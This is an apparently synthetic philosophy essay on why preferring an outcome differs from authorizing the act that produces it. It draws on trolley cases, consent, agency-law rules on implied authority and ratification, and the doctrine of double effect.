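# Why endorsing an outcome differs from authorizing the act that produces it

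## Endorsing an outcome and authorizing an act

Outcome endorsement means ranking one state of affairs above the alternatives, or being glad if it comes about. Act authorization means giving a particular agent permission to do a particular act, which changes what that agent may do. People often do both, but not always. A patient's relatives may hope that a donor heart arrives tonight, but their hope doesn't give anyone permission to take one. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people who welcome a result but refuse permission for the act that produces it have a good reason or only a bias. The disagreement is harder to resolve when many people endorse the outcome and someone has to combine their views.

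*Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes a case called Voting Footbridge that involves both attitudes. A trolley will kill five people unless a robot first pushes a heavy man into its path, and the robot obeys the majority vote of a group of onlookers. Nobody asks the man whether he consents. Chappell uses the case to argue about how onlookers with moral scruples should vote, but it is useful apart from that argument because an onlooker can take at least four different attitudes to the push.

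### Four attitudes to one push

Someone can prefer a result, in the sense of ranking "five alive, one dead" above "one alive, five dead", without liking anything about either. A reader makes this point in a comment on Chappell's post *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). Six killers each want to murder someone for fun, and if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. The reader might prefer that the sixth succeed rather than the other five, while detesting what the sixth does and wishing that all six would fail. Chappell accepts this, and adds that someone with this preference would still feel some extra dismay if the greater evil came about.

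She can also be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, treats such gladness as a preference for what actually happened over what would have happened otherwise; it need not feel like happiness. One of Harman's examples is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has the child, she will love him and reasonably be glad that she did not wait. Harman holds that she should still wait. Her later gladness is reasonable because she loves an actual child, but when she makes the choice there is no such child to love. Reasonable gladness later on therefore does not prove that the choice was right, though Harman allows that it can be a fair sign in ordinary cases, such as staying in to finish a paper instead of going to a movie. A daughter of one of the five on the track might be glad all her life that the robot pushed, but her gladness would not settle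 how the onlookers ought to have voted. It would not ratify the push either, because ratification means affirming, after the fact, an act that another person did on one's behalf, and the robot was not acting for her.

A judgment about whether the push is permissible is a third attitude. It concerns the act, and it can conflict with the preference. Chappell imagines a bystander who wants the five saved so badly that he shouts "Push!" but who, when the man on the bridge invites him to do it himself, declines because killing is wrong. Chappell finds this position absurd and many deontologists do not, but in either case a person can hold it.

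The fourth attitude is authorization. Unlike the other three, it changes whether an act is permissible when it comes from the right person. An onlooker who judges the push permissible is only giving her opinion, and if she is mistaken, the push is still impermissible. A patient's consent, however, turns what would have been an assault into surgery. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) observes in *The Trolley Problem* that any plausible theory of rights has to leave room for people to waive them. She also describes a man killed when a bystander diverts a trolley away from five others. He "did not volunteer his life so that the five might live", she writes, so the bystander made that decision for him.

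Anyone can have a preference or an opinion about the push, but authorizing it takes standing, and it is not obvious that a crowd of onlookers has any. The ballot in Voting Footbridge does not distinguish between preferring, approving and authorizing. One onlooker votes yes because she wants the five to live, another because he has concluded that pushing is permissible, and a third because she believes the group is entitled to give the order. The robot pushes whatever their reasons. A yes vote also helps to cause a death, so it does more than express an attitude, and Chappell grants that it might make the voter complicit.

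### Switch, Footbridge and Transplant

Three older cases are the background to Chappell's. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by shoving him into its path. In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up is a match for all of them. The surgeon asks for his organs and he refuses, but the surgeon could operate anyway.

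Thomson discusses all three cases, building on Philippa Foot's earlier problem about a trolley driver. In each, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does not. Yet Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley, and reported that everybody she asked ruled out both the shove and the operation.

Philosophers today agree less than that. In PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* results from a 2020 survey, 63% of 1,736 respondents favored switching or leaned that way, and 13% were against it. In PhilPeople's *Footbridge* results, 22% of 1,740 favored pushing and 56% were against it. The survey question was what one ought to do, whereas Thomson had asked what one may do, so a philosopher who thinks that turning the trolley is allowed but optional had no obvious answer to pick. Still, the drop from 63% to 22% is far too large to be explained by wording that both questions share,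 and the number of lives cannot explain it either.

Thomson adds a variation on Transplant. Suppose the five need organs because the surgeon poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money, and that he now repents. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people, and if he operates, he will have killed only the young man whose organs he takes. Thomson accepts that killing five is worse than killing one, and so that the surgeon's record will be worse if he leaves the young man alone. But she holds that he must not operate. She concludes that ranking acts from bad to worse does not by itself settle which of them a person may do.

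### Consequentialism, deontology and constraints

Consequentialists would dispute that verdict, because they hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. On this view, if nothing matters in Transplant except the six lives, and each counts the same, the surgeon should operate. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the dispute as one about whether the good or the right has priority. Consequentialists first say which states of affairs are good and then work out which acts are right, while on the familiar deontological theories an act that breaks a moral norm is forbidden however much good it would do.

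Many of the norms that deontologists defend are constraints. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) says that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits an agent from performing one such act even to prevent two or more other people from each performing a morally comparable one. Under ordinary morality, for example, a person may not break a promise even if doing so would stop two other people from breaking similar promises.

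The definition of a constraint needs the phrase "morally comparable". Without it, even classical utilitarianism, the standard example of a theory with no constraints, would have one, because it forbids anyone to produce less than the most utility possible, even to stop two others from doing so. But in such a situation, a person's act falls short of the maximum only if it loses more utility than the other two failures combined. The act is therefore not morally comparable to the failures it would prevent, so the prohibition is not a constraint.

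Footbridge and Transplant do not quite test a constraint as Portmore defines it. The five die of a runaway trolley or of organ failure, and a person might refuse to push only because she thinks killing is much worse than letting die. A sharper test is Thomson's story of a villain who will bring a ceiling down on five people unless someone else sends lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, because the choice is then between one killing and five. A consequentialist can agree that killing is bad in itself, but killings then become something to minimize, other things being equal, as Rawling explains in *Deontology*, and that favors sending the fumes. Thomson thinks it would be wrong to send them, and a constraint against killing would explain why.

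A constraint can stop applying when enough good is at stake. Portmore finds it plausible that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent, unthreatening person against that person's will unless the killing produces at least 1,000 units of good. Someone who holds such a rule can refuse to kill one person to save five but accept killing one to save a whole town.

The two camps also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Portmore is a consequentialist who wants to keep constraints, so he lets different people have different ends. Each person aims to minimize the promises they themselves break, so no one has to break a promise to reduce the total number broken. On such a theory, the best outcome from the onlookers' standpoint may not be the best from the pusher's, so their preference for the result gives the pusher little guidance about whether to push.

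### From endorsement to permission in five steps

Suppose that every onlooker in Voting Footbridge sincerely prefers that the five survive. It is tempting to reason from there to the push, and the reasoning has a general form:

1. People individually endorse an outcome O.
2. If they do, the group endorses O.
3. Endorsing O commits a person or a group to approving an act A, without which O will not come about.
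4. If the group approves A, an agent that serves the group may do A.
5. So the agent may do A.

In Chappell's case, the outcome O is that the five survive and the one dies, the act A is the push, and the agent is the robot.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and it would be false if people stopped favoring O once they heard a full description of it. The description "five alive and one dead" leaves out how the one died. Chappell imagines one bystander who shouts "Push!" and another, Anders, who yells "No!" and might even tackle the pusher, because he does not want anyone to push people off bridges. Anders would be pleased to see the five survive, but he would not endorse an outcome in which they survive because someone was pushed.

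Premise 2 looks safe when everyone agrees about a single outcome. It would be false if a group's view were something other than the sum of its members' views. Majority voting raises a known difficulty here, because it can give a group contradictory answers to connected questions even when each voter is consistent.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 3, which would be false if a person could consistently want a result and hold that the only available means to it is forbidden. Consequentialists have a principle that seems to rule this out. The philosopher Kieran Setiya calls it the action-preference nexus, and *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), another of Chappell's posts, quotes it: of the actions open to you, you should perform one whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest. Even someone who accepts the nexus needs more to reach premise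 3. The nexus concerns the outcomes people *should* prefer, while premise 1 concerns the ones they do prefer. The nexus also covers only how each person should act, not whether to approve of what somebody else does, and approving is all the onlookers can do if the robot does the pushing.

Premise 4 would be false if the group had no power to give the permission in question. Groups often have such power. A club, for example, can instruct its treasurer to spend the club's money even if some members object. But the right not to be shoved off a bridge belongs to the man standing on it, and a unanimous crowd may be no more able than a single passer-by to waive it for him.

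The argument has another problem between premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 yields only a commitment to approve A, and people can be committed to conclusions that they have never drawn and would resist if they heard them stated. The word "approve" can also change meaning between the premises. Premise 3 is most plausible if approving A means judging it permissible, because someone who badly wants O is under at least some pressure to think that A is all right. Premise 4 is most plausible if approving A means authorizing it, because agents ordinarily need their principals' permission and not just their good opinion. If the meaning changes, step 5 does not follow, so a defender of the argument has to use one meaning in both premises. If "approve" means "judge permissible", premise 4 implies that a group's moral opinion is enough to license its agent. If it means "authorize", premise 3 implies that people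 who want a result must also give permission for whatever it takes to get it.

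## From wanting a result to permitting the means

According to premise 3, which concerns the will, people who endorse the survival of the five must also approve the push. According to premise 4, which concerns permission, the robot may carry out the push once the onlookers approve it. A defense of premise 3 has to start with the old distinction between wishing for something and choosing it.

### Wish and choice

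Aristotle points out in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can wish for things she cannot bring about, such as immortality or a particular athlete's victory. People choose only what they think their own efforts could achieve. Wish, he adds, "relates rather to the end, choice to the means". People wish to be healthy, and they choose the acts that will make them healthy.

His next chapter, which appears in Cleveland State University's *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, explains how deliberation leads from a wish to a choice. A doctor takes healing as his end without deliberating about it. He works backwards, asking what would produce it, and what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do himself. If a step is impossible, for example because he needs money he cannot get, he gives up the search, though he can still wish that the patient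 were well.

An onlooker at the footbridge who has no vote can only wish that the five survive. If she is given a vote, she can choose the push. Aristotle counts what our friends can do for us as in a sense within our own power, because the action starts with us, and a robot that obeys votes is similar. But her wish does not show how she will vote. Working backwards from the survival of the five, she comes to the push, and she may stop there because she thinks it wrong, much as Aristotle's doctor stops for lack of money. The cases differ because the push is possible, whereas the doctor stops at something impossible. Kant's account of willing seems to let a rational person stop only when the means are impossible.

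### Willing the end and willing the means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant holds that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. He thinks this follows from what willing is, because to will a result is to think of oneself as causing it, and so as doing whatever that requires. Wishing involves no such thought, and Kant separately contrasts a mere wish with summoning every means in one's control. A man who only wishes he knew Greek is not irrational if he never opens a grammar book. But if he has set himself to learn Greek and knows he needs a grammar book, his reasoning is at fault if he never opens one.

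Premise 3 would therefore be plausible if endorsing an outcome were a kind of willing, but it is only ranking the outcome or being glad of it. People can rank the possible outcomes of a war that ended centuries ago, though they cannot will any of them. A defender of the argument can use Kant's principle only by assuming that the onlookers intend the rescue rather than merely prefer it.

Even intending a result is not enough to permit the means. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, observes that someone who intends an end but not the means she knows to be necessary can become coherent either by intending the means or by abandoning the end. In one of his examples, Carla is determined to destroy Ralph's reputation. She would be irrational to keep that aim while passing up every chance to slander him, but her determination gives her no reason to spread malicious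 rumors, and she should drop the aim instead.

White's general argument is that whether a goal is worth adopting depends partly on what one would have to do to reach it, so people have to weigh the case for and against the means before they decide. If the decision then gave them a further reason to take the means, they could create justifications just by deciding. White imagines deciding to rotate his square bathroom tiles by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. The decision gives him no reason to tear up the floor. Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, likewise holds that an intention is not a reason for taking the means, even though a strict requirement connects the two.

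The survival of five people is obviously a better end than rotated tiles, and a defender of premise 3 could say that good ends justify whatever they require. White considers a view of this kind. A parent who ought to see that her child gets an education ought, in normal circumstances, to enroll the child in school, even if she doesn't intend to educate the child. By the same reasoning, if the onlookers ought to see that the five are saved, perhaps they ought to approve the push. But this argument relies on an obligation to save the five and no longer uses the onlookers' preferences. Whether there is such an obligation also depends on whether the push is acceptable, which is the point in dispute.

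A further problem arises when an end is good but optional. In White's example, he could spend the afternoon with his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, but he only has time for one. He must cross the river to see Gilly, but crossing would be pointless if he has settled on the exhibition. White concludes that people have reasons to take a step *for the sake of* an end, rather than reasons simply to take the step.

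A weaker version of premise 3 still holds. People who intend an outcome and know it requires a certain act must either accept the act or stop intending the outcome. An onlooker who rejects the push must stop intending the rescue, but she can still hope for it.

### Consent changes what others may do

Even if the onlookers accept the push, Premise 4 requires that their acceptance give the robot permission. Philosophers call consent a normative power because its point is to change what someone else may do. Promising and commanding are also normative powers. Suppose a woman tells her neighbor to help himself to the ladder in her shed. Philosophers disagree about whether her consent is the words themselves or a decision they express. On both views, she permits a particular person to do a particular thing, and she can do so because the ladder is hers.

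Consent matters even more when someone proposes to use a person rather than an object. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, defends an interpretation of Kant's rule against using others merely as means. On her account, someone breaks the rule if she uses another person for her own ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on the other's genuine and actual consent. The consent must cover that particular use. A man who has agreed to stand on a bridge, or who has said he would like the five people on the track to live, has not agreed to stop a trolley with his body.

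Kleingeld tests her account on a medical researcher, Immanuela, who takes due care to obtain every subject's consent. In one case, the subject's identical twin tricks her by posing as the subject and signing the consent form. Kleingeld thinks Immanuela acted correctly, because she made consent a condition and a third party deceived her. But the twin's signature did not waive any of the subject's rights. Onlookers who vote yes likewise cannot waive the rights of the man on the bridge, and nobody has an excuse for mistaking their votes for his consent.

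Adding more votes does not help. No single onlooker can waive the man's right not to be pushed, so if ten of them vote yes, ten people without the power have agreed with one another. A vote settles how a group will use a power it already has. If the man himself has a ballot and freely votes to be pushed, the moral position does change, but it changes because of his vote and would do so whatever the others wanted. (An agreement made before anyone knew who would be on the bridge raises separate questions about consent to risk.)

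A majority of the onlookers can't authorize the push the way a legislature can authorize a tax. Few people call it theft when a legislature taxes a citizen who voted against the tax. Theories of political authority try to explain where the legislature gets this power, for instance from a fair procedure or from the duties of people who share a state. The onlookers have no such source of authority, because they merely happen to be near the same bridge. The number of lives saved doesn't give their vote authority either, because if enough lives can outweigh the man's right, the robot may push him without a vote.

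### He would have agreed, and they know best

Some Kantians whom Kleingeld opposes, among them Claudia Blöser, think the rule concerns what a person could rationally consent to, not what he has consented to. A defender of premise 4 might use that idea to argue that the man would have agreed if he had thought about it impartially. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the standard objection in "The Original Position" (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man who does not know his painting's value would have accepted $100 for it on Monday. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have accepted on Monday does not entitle the would-be buyer to have the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

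Dworkin still saw some use in hypothetical agreement. The reasons that would have led someone to agree may be good ones, but they must then be judged without appeal to the idea of a contract. Surgeons do operate on unconscious patients who they presume would consent, but that presumption substitutes for an answer the patient cannot give, and a competent patient's refusal overrides it. In Thomson's Transplant case, the surgeon asked the young man for his organs and he refused, so the surgeon cannot rely on presumed consent.

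Another defense of premise 4 is that the onlookers are right. Perhaps they have thought harder than the man has, and the push really is best. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that good judgment doesn't amount to authority without some further premise, and he calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly what her neighbor should eat, and the neighbor may still ask what gives her any say over his dinner. Estlund still defends a democratic state's right to issue commands, partly on the ground that its procedures tend to reach good decisions.

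Estlund also suggests one such premise, which he calls normative consent: if it would be wrong for a person to refuse someone's authority, the refusal may have no effect. After a plane crash, a passenger who refuses a flight attendant's orders while others need help may still have a duty to obey. Applying this to the footbridge would require showing that it would be wrong for the man to refuse to die for five strangers. Most people would think him heroic if he agreed, and it is hard to see how he could also be obliged to agree.

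### What an agent may infer from a goal

In everyday life, however, people routinely permit the means by asking for a result. Someone who hires a driver to take a package across the country does not list the gas stations, but the driver is still allowed to buy gas on the employer's account. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, makes this a general rule and is the best evidence for premises 3 and 4.

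The main American statement of the rule is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a systematic summary of the case law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal shows assent to an agent's acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees. The agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that she "wishes the agent so to act". Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) prints in full, extends this authority to "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's example is the package driver, who may buy fuel but not a gaming system. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on transnational commercial law, gives a similar rule for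 acts reasonably necessary to the principal's purposes.

A principal can therefore authorize an act she never mentioned, and perhaps never thought of, just by setting an objective. This is very close to premises 3 and 4. It also makes sense, because an agent who needed separate permission for every step would be of little use.

The rule has limits where the footbridge argument is weakest. The agent has to consider what this principal would take her words to cover in this context. If he knows that she wants the result but would refuse a particular means, he cannot reasonably believe that she wishes him to use it, however effective it is. Unusual acts need express permission. Lumen Learning explains in a textbook that a manager hired to run a business may buy goods and hire staff but may not sell part of the business or move its premises on his own initiative.

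The rule also presupposes an appointment, and a majority's support for a result does not appoint whoever pursues it. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a successful ballot initiative to amend California's constitution tried to defend the amendment in federal court after state officials declined to. The Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state or its citizens, because they owed California no fiduciary duties and nobody in the state controlled how they ran the case. Scholars dispute the ruling's treatment of who may sue in federal court, but the case illustrates that an agency relationship requires much more than shared enthusiasm for a result.

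The most important limit is that authorizing an act does not weaken the claims of outsiders it harms. As Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains, if a principal authorizes her agent to injure someone, she becomes liable for the injury and the agent remains liable too. The victim can therefore sue both, because the authorization settles matters only between the principal and her agent. Likewise, a club that votes to have its treasurer break a rival's arm becomes an accomplice, and the vote does not excuse the treasurer.

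Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* explains the rules of agency as a way of assigning costs and benefits, so that people who act through others cannot escape the consequences of their choices. If she is right, implied authority concerns who should pay when an agent acts, not what the agent was permitted to do, so it supports premise 4 even less.

### Ratification

Agency law also gives legal force to ratification. *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), an American Law Institute news item, quotes the Restatement's definition, under which a ratified act has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". It reports a case in which a company had sent an unlawful advertising text message and the plaintiff argued that five other businesses had ratified it. Four could not have, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth did have an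 agency relationship with the sender, but it had not ratified the message because it did not know about the violation and had no reason to investigate.

Knowledge is the central condition of ratification. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Third Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and assent to something specific. She describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client later received the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer that had paid the settlement argued that the client ratified it by keeping this money. The court would not treat his conduct as clear ratification of his lawyer's act without further inquiry into the facts.

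DeMott adds that keeping a benefit can count as evidence of ratification if the benefit came from the unauthorized act and the principal knew how it was obtained. Someone who ratifies usually cannot ratify only the parts she likes. If the agent won a contract by misrepresentation, a principal who affirms the contract also takes on the legal consequences of the misrepresentation. Merely being glad of the result does not create that liability. The person ratifying must also have had the power to authorize the act, a condition that appears in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a model instruction for California juries. The onlookers had no power to waive the man's right before the push, so they cannot waive it afterwards.

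### Selling a house by June

Suppose Nora tells Ben, "Get my house sold by June," and nothing else. Ben agrees. The table applies the rules to some things he might then do.

| What Ben does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs the house, advertises it at ordinary cost and shows it to buyers | Authorized | These are normal steps toward a sale |
| Signs a sale contract in Nora's name at a fair price | Ratifiable | Contracts to sell land generally need a signed writing, and so does an agent's authority to make them; Nora only spoke |
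| Orders a $60,000 kitchen to attract buyers | Ratifiable | The expense is extraordinary, but Nora can accept it once she knows the facts |
| Sells the house to a company that he secretly owns | Ratifiable | Ben has broken his duty of loyalty; Nora can affirm the sale only if she learns who the buyer is |
| Forges a neighbor's signature to release a right of way across the drive | Neither | Only the neighbor can release it |
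| Changes the locks on a tenant whose lease runs to December | Neither | The tenant's right to stay is not Nora's to waive |

Suppose no buyer will complete the purchase before June while the tenant is there. Locking him out is then necessary to Nora's objective, but Ben still isn't permitted to do it. If he does it anyway and Nora approves when she hears about it, a court could treat her approval as ratification and hold her liable along with Ben. But her approval would not make the lockout permissible or give either of them a right against the tenant.

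Suppose instead that Nora and her two brothers own the house equally. Together, the three can appoint Ben as their agent. If Nora and one brother want to sell and the other refuses, the two of them can instruct Ben about their own shares, but their majority doesn't entitle them to sell the third. They can usually ask a court to order a sale of the whole house. The court's power comes from the law of co-ownership, and the reluctant brother gets a hearing, unlike the man on the footbridge.

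AI agents given a one-sentence goal face Ben's problem too, but his case is enough to show how far the law supports the argument. When a group appoints an agent to pursue an objective within the group's own rights, premises 3 and 4 are often both true, unless the group has ruled out the act. They fail when the act takes something from someone who has not agreed.

### When the act produces the approval

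Later approval is hardest to assess when the act has changed the person who gives it. Suppose a man drinks heavily and has refused all help, so his sister has him taken to a locked clinic. A year later he is sober and thanks her. One might say he has now authorized what she did, or at least that she was right to count on his approval.

This has some force in the case of children. Gerald Dworkin, in "Paternalism" (1972), describes parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later welcome them. The law also sometimes gives weight to the judgment of a person who has regained capacity. DeMott reports that in the United States someone who has recovered from a temporary incapacity can ratify a contract that an agent made for her while she was incapacitated. English and Scots law additionally require her to have had capacity when the agent acted, a restriction that DeMott thinks is unwarranted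 for individuals. If the brother was too ill to judge and the clinic restored his judgment, his thanks carry real weight.

But an intervention can also instill the values by which the person later approves of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their will. Rawls says it would be wrong to subject them to this process, even though both would eventually accept their new beliefs conscientiously. Since the two would end up approving of opposite conversions, their approval cannot show that either conversion was an improvement.

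The same reasoning applies to evidence about the clinic. If 95% of the patients the treatment helped are grateful afterward, and so are 95% of those it harmed, then a patient's gratitude is no evidence about whether the treatment helped. Gratitude is informative only to the extent that patients harmed by the treatment would say so.

Even if the treatment did him good, the brother may now have a job and a marriage that he would not have had without the clinic, and he could hardly wish the treatment undone without wishing them away. American agency law has a rule for a principal in a comparable position. DeMott gives the example of an agent who lends his principal's money without authority to a borrower who then becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy because she would otherwise lose all the money. In doing so she treats the loan as hers, but the agent is still liable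 to her for having made it.

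## Harm used as a means and harm as a side effect

The man on the footbridge has not agreed to be pushed, and the onlookers cannot agree for him. The man on the side track in Switch has not agreed to be killed either, yet most philosophers in the 2020 survey would turn the trolley onto him. Lack of consent therefore cannot fully explain why so many people accept one killing and reject the other. The best-known explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible even when the same harm would be impermissible if intended as a means.

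### The four conditions

The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, he argued that a person may kill an attacker if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic theologians later turned the idea into a test. In the version that Joseph Mangan gave in 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

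1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Philosophers often illustrate the test with two bombers. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing the blast will also kill civilians. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve.

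| Condition | Switch | Footbridge | Tactical bombing | Terror bombing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act acceptable in itself | Yes | Doubtful, since shoving a man wrongs him even if he lands safely | Yes, if the war is just | No |
| Harm not intended | Yes | No, on the usual reading | Yes | No |
| Harm not the means | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Good effect important enough | Yes, five lives for one | Yes, five lives for one | Depends on the target | Depends on what it achieves |

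The traditional doctrine absolutely forbids the push and the terror raid. A weaker, secular version holds only that harm used as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguishes harm used as a means from harm as a side effect by asking what happens if the victim survives. If the man on the side track found a foothold and clung to the wall as the trolley went by, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. Foot contrasts the driver with a judge who plans to hang an innocent man so that rioters will spare five hostages. If the hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill the man, because the plan requires his death.

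An outcome ranking leaves this difference out, because "one dead, five alive" describes Switch and Footbridge equally well. Thomson considers a test that does separate such cases: whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander at the switch could, but the agent on the footbridge could not, because there would be nobody to push.

The philosopher Howard Nye's *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* gives a reason to doubt that the ranking can be repaired by putting the causal story into it. On that repair, five people saved by a man's body would be a worse outcome than five people saved while a man dies nearby. But suppose an avalanche kills one person and spares five. The result is no better or worse if his body shielded the others than if the snow just fell on him. The difference between means and side effects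 seems to matter for what people may do, even where it doesn't affect how good the result is. If so, a person at a switch and a person on a bridge can rank the outcomes identically, but only the person at the switch may act on the ranking. Premise 3 would then be false, because endorsing the survival of the five would not commit anyone to approving whatever brings it about.

The doctrine does not excuse every harm that falls outside a person's plan. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They wanted only to make a living, but they were still murderers. Some harms even seem wrong although they meet all four conditions. In another of Foot's cases, doctors can save five patients only by making a gas whose fumes will kill a sixth. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, adds a bomb that would stop the trolley but would also kill a bystander with a flying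 fragment. Neither death is a means to anything, and yet both Foot and Kamm think these rescues impermissible. The doctrine may therefore explain what is wrong with the push without explaining why turning the trolley is allowed. (Foot herself came to think that the difference between harming people and failing to help them explained more.)

### Intending the push but not the death

A second difficulty is that the doctrine's defenders need to say how close an effect must be to what a person is aiming at before it counts as part of the aim. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and Foot also gives the classic example of it. A party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave with floodwater rising behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they do not want to kill him, only to blast him out of the cave, and that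 his death is merely a foreseen consequence. Foot finds this argument ridiculous and expects the doctrine's defenders to reject it too.

The pusher on the footbridge can make the same excuse. Nye points out that the trolley's collision with the man's body saves the five, and that his death moments later does nothing for them. The pusher could truthfully say that he would be delighted if the man got up and walked away. Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about terror bombing in *Morality and Consequences* (1981), where he noted that the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. McMahan (1994) writes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that so narrow a notion of what people intend makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

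One reply is that being hit by a trolley is itself the harm. Nye rejects this because the man might die hours later in a hospital, so his death is a different event from the collision.

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, offers a more promising answer that doesn't require the agent to intend any harm. Quinn distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In harmful direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and the harm to them comes at least partly from that involvement. In harmful indirect agency, either he intends no such involvement or the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. The pusher needs the trolley to hit the man, and the collision kills him, so this is direct agency even if the pusher hopes the man will live. The same is true of the cavers, who need the explosion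 to move the man's body, and the terror bomber, who needs his bombs to strike civilians. The bystander in Switch doesn't need anything to happen to the man on the side track, so this is indirect agency.

Quinn thinks harmful direct agency is harder to justify because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. This is close to the Kantian objection to using people merely as means, and it explains why the pusher cannot defend himself by saying he would regret the death.

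The revision also applies to some acts that most people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to shield the others. Defenders of the traditional doctrine say that he foresees his death without intending it, but Quinn's definition classifies his act as direct agency. Quinn can reply that direct agency is not always wrong and only needs more good to justify it. The soldier also volunteers, so he makes no presumption about using anyone else. But if the sacrifice is permissible because he chose it, the doctrine of double effect no longer explains why it is permissible.

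### A loop in the track

Thomson's Loop case is a problem for any theory that relies on the idea of using people. In Loop, the side track curves around and rejoins the main track, so the trolley would hit the five from the other side if the man on the side track were not large enough to stop it. The bystander needs the man to be there, because otherwise turning the trolley would save nobody. But the bystander does exactly what he would do in Switch, and Thomson could not believe that a little extra track made a major moral difference. She concluded that the bystander may turn the trolley, and that no plausible account of using a person would condemn the surgeon in Transplant without also condemning this bystander.

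A defender of the doctrine can accept that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. Some people feel less comfortable about it than about Switch, and a small change in the track can greatly change what a plan depends on. The defender can also question Thomson's original verdict about Switch, as she later did herself. Kamm describes Thomson's reasoning in a 2008 article. If the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself, he would not be permitted to sacrifice the workman for a good deed when he could sacrifice himself instead. He would not be obliged to die either, so he could leave the trolley alone. Thomson came to think that a bystander without this third option may not turn the trolley either. If she was right, Loop no longer shows that using someone can be permissible, because turning the trolley is wrong with or without the extra track. Kamm resists this conclusion and tries to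 defend something like Thomson's earlier view.

### Whether intentions affect permissibility

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon make a more basic objection, arguing that an agent's intentions bear on his character or on how well he reasoned but do not determine whether he may do the act. Kamm's example is a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track. His murderous aim shows that he is a bad man, but it would be strange to tell him to let the five die because of it. Thomson mocks the idea that a bomber pilot should decide whether he may drop his bombs by examining what he would intend in dropping them.

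Nye argues that caring about one's own intentions in this way is worse than strange. Suppose you can save either five swimmers or a rival of yours, and you are going to save the five. Some mind readers promise to rescue a child as well, but only if you act partly with the intention that your rival die. Assume that you can choose your intentions, and that your rival will drown either way and never know what you intended. Nye says it would be monstrous to refuse, because you would be letting a child die to keep your own intentions pure.

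In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) replies that critics like Thomson misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes types of act from particular instances of them. If the doctrine is about types, turning the trolley could be judged by whether there is an acceptable plan for doing it, whatever plan this driver has. There is one, because turning the trolley would save the five even if the man on the side track were unharmed, so even a driver with bad intentions may turn it. There is no such plan for the footbridge, because every plan that saves the five by pushing the man relies on the trolley hitting him.

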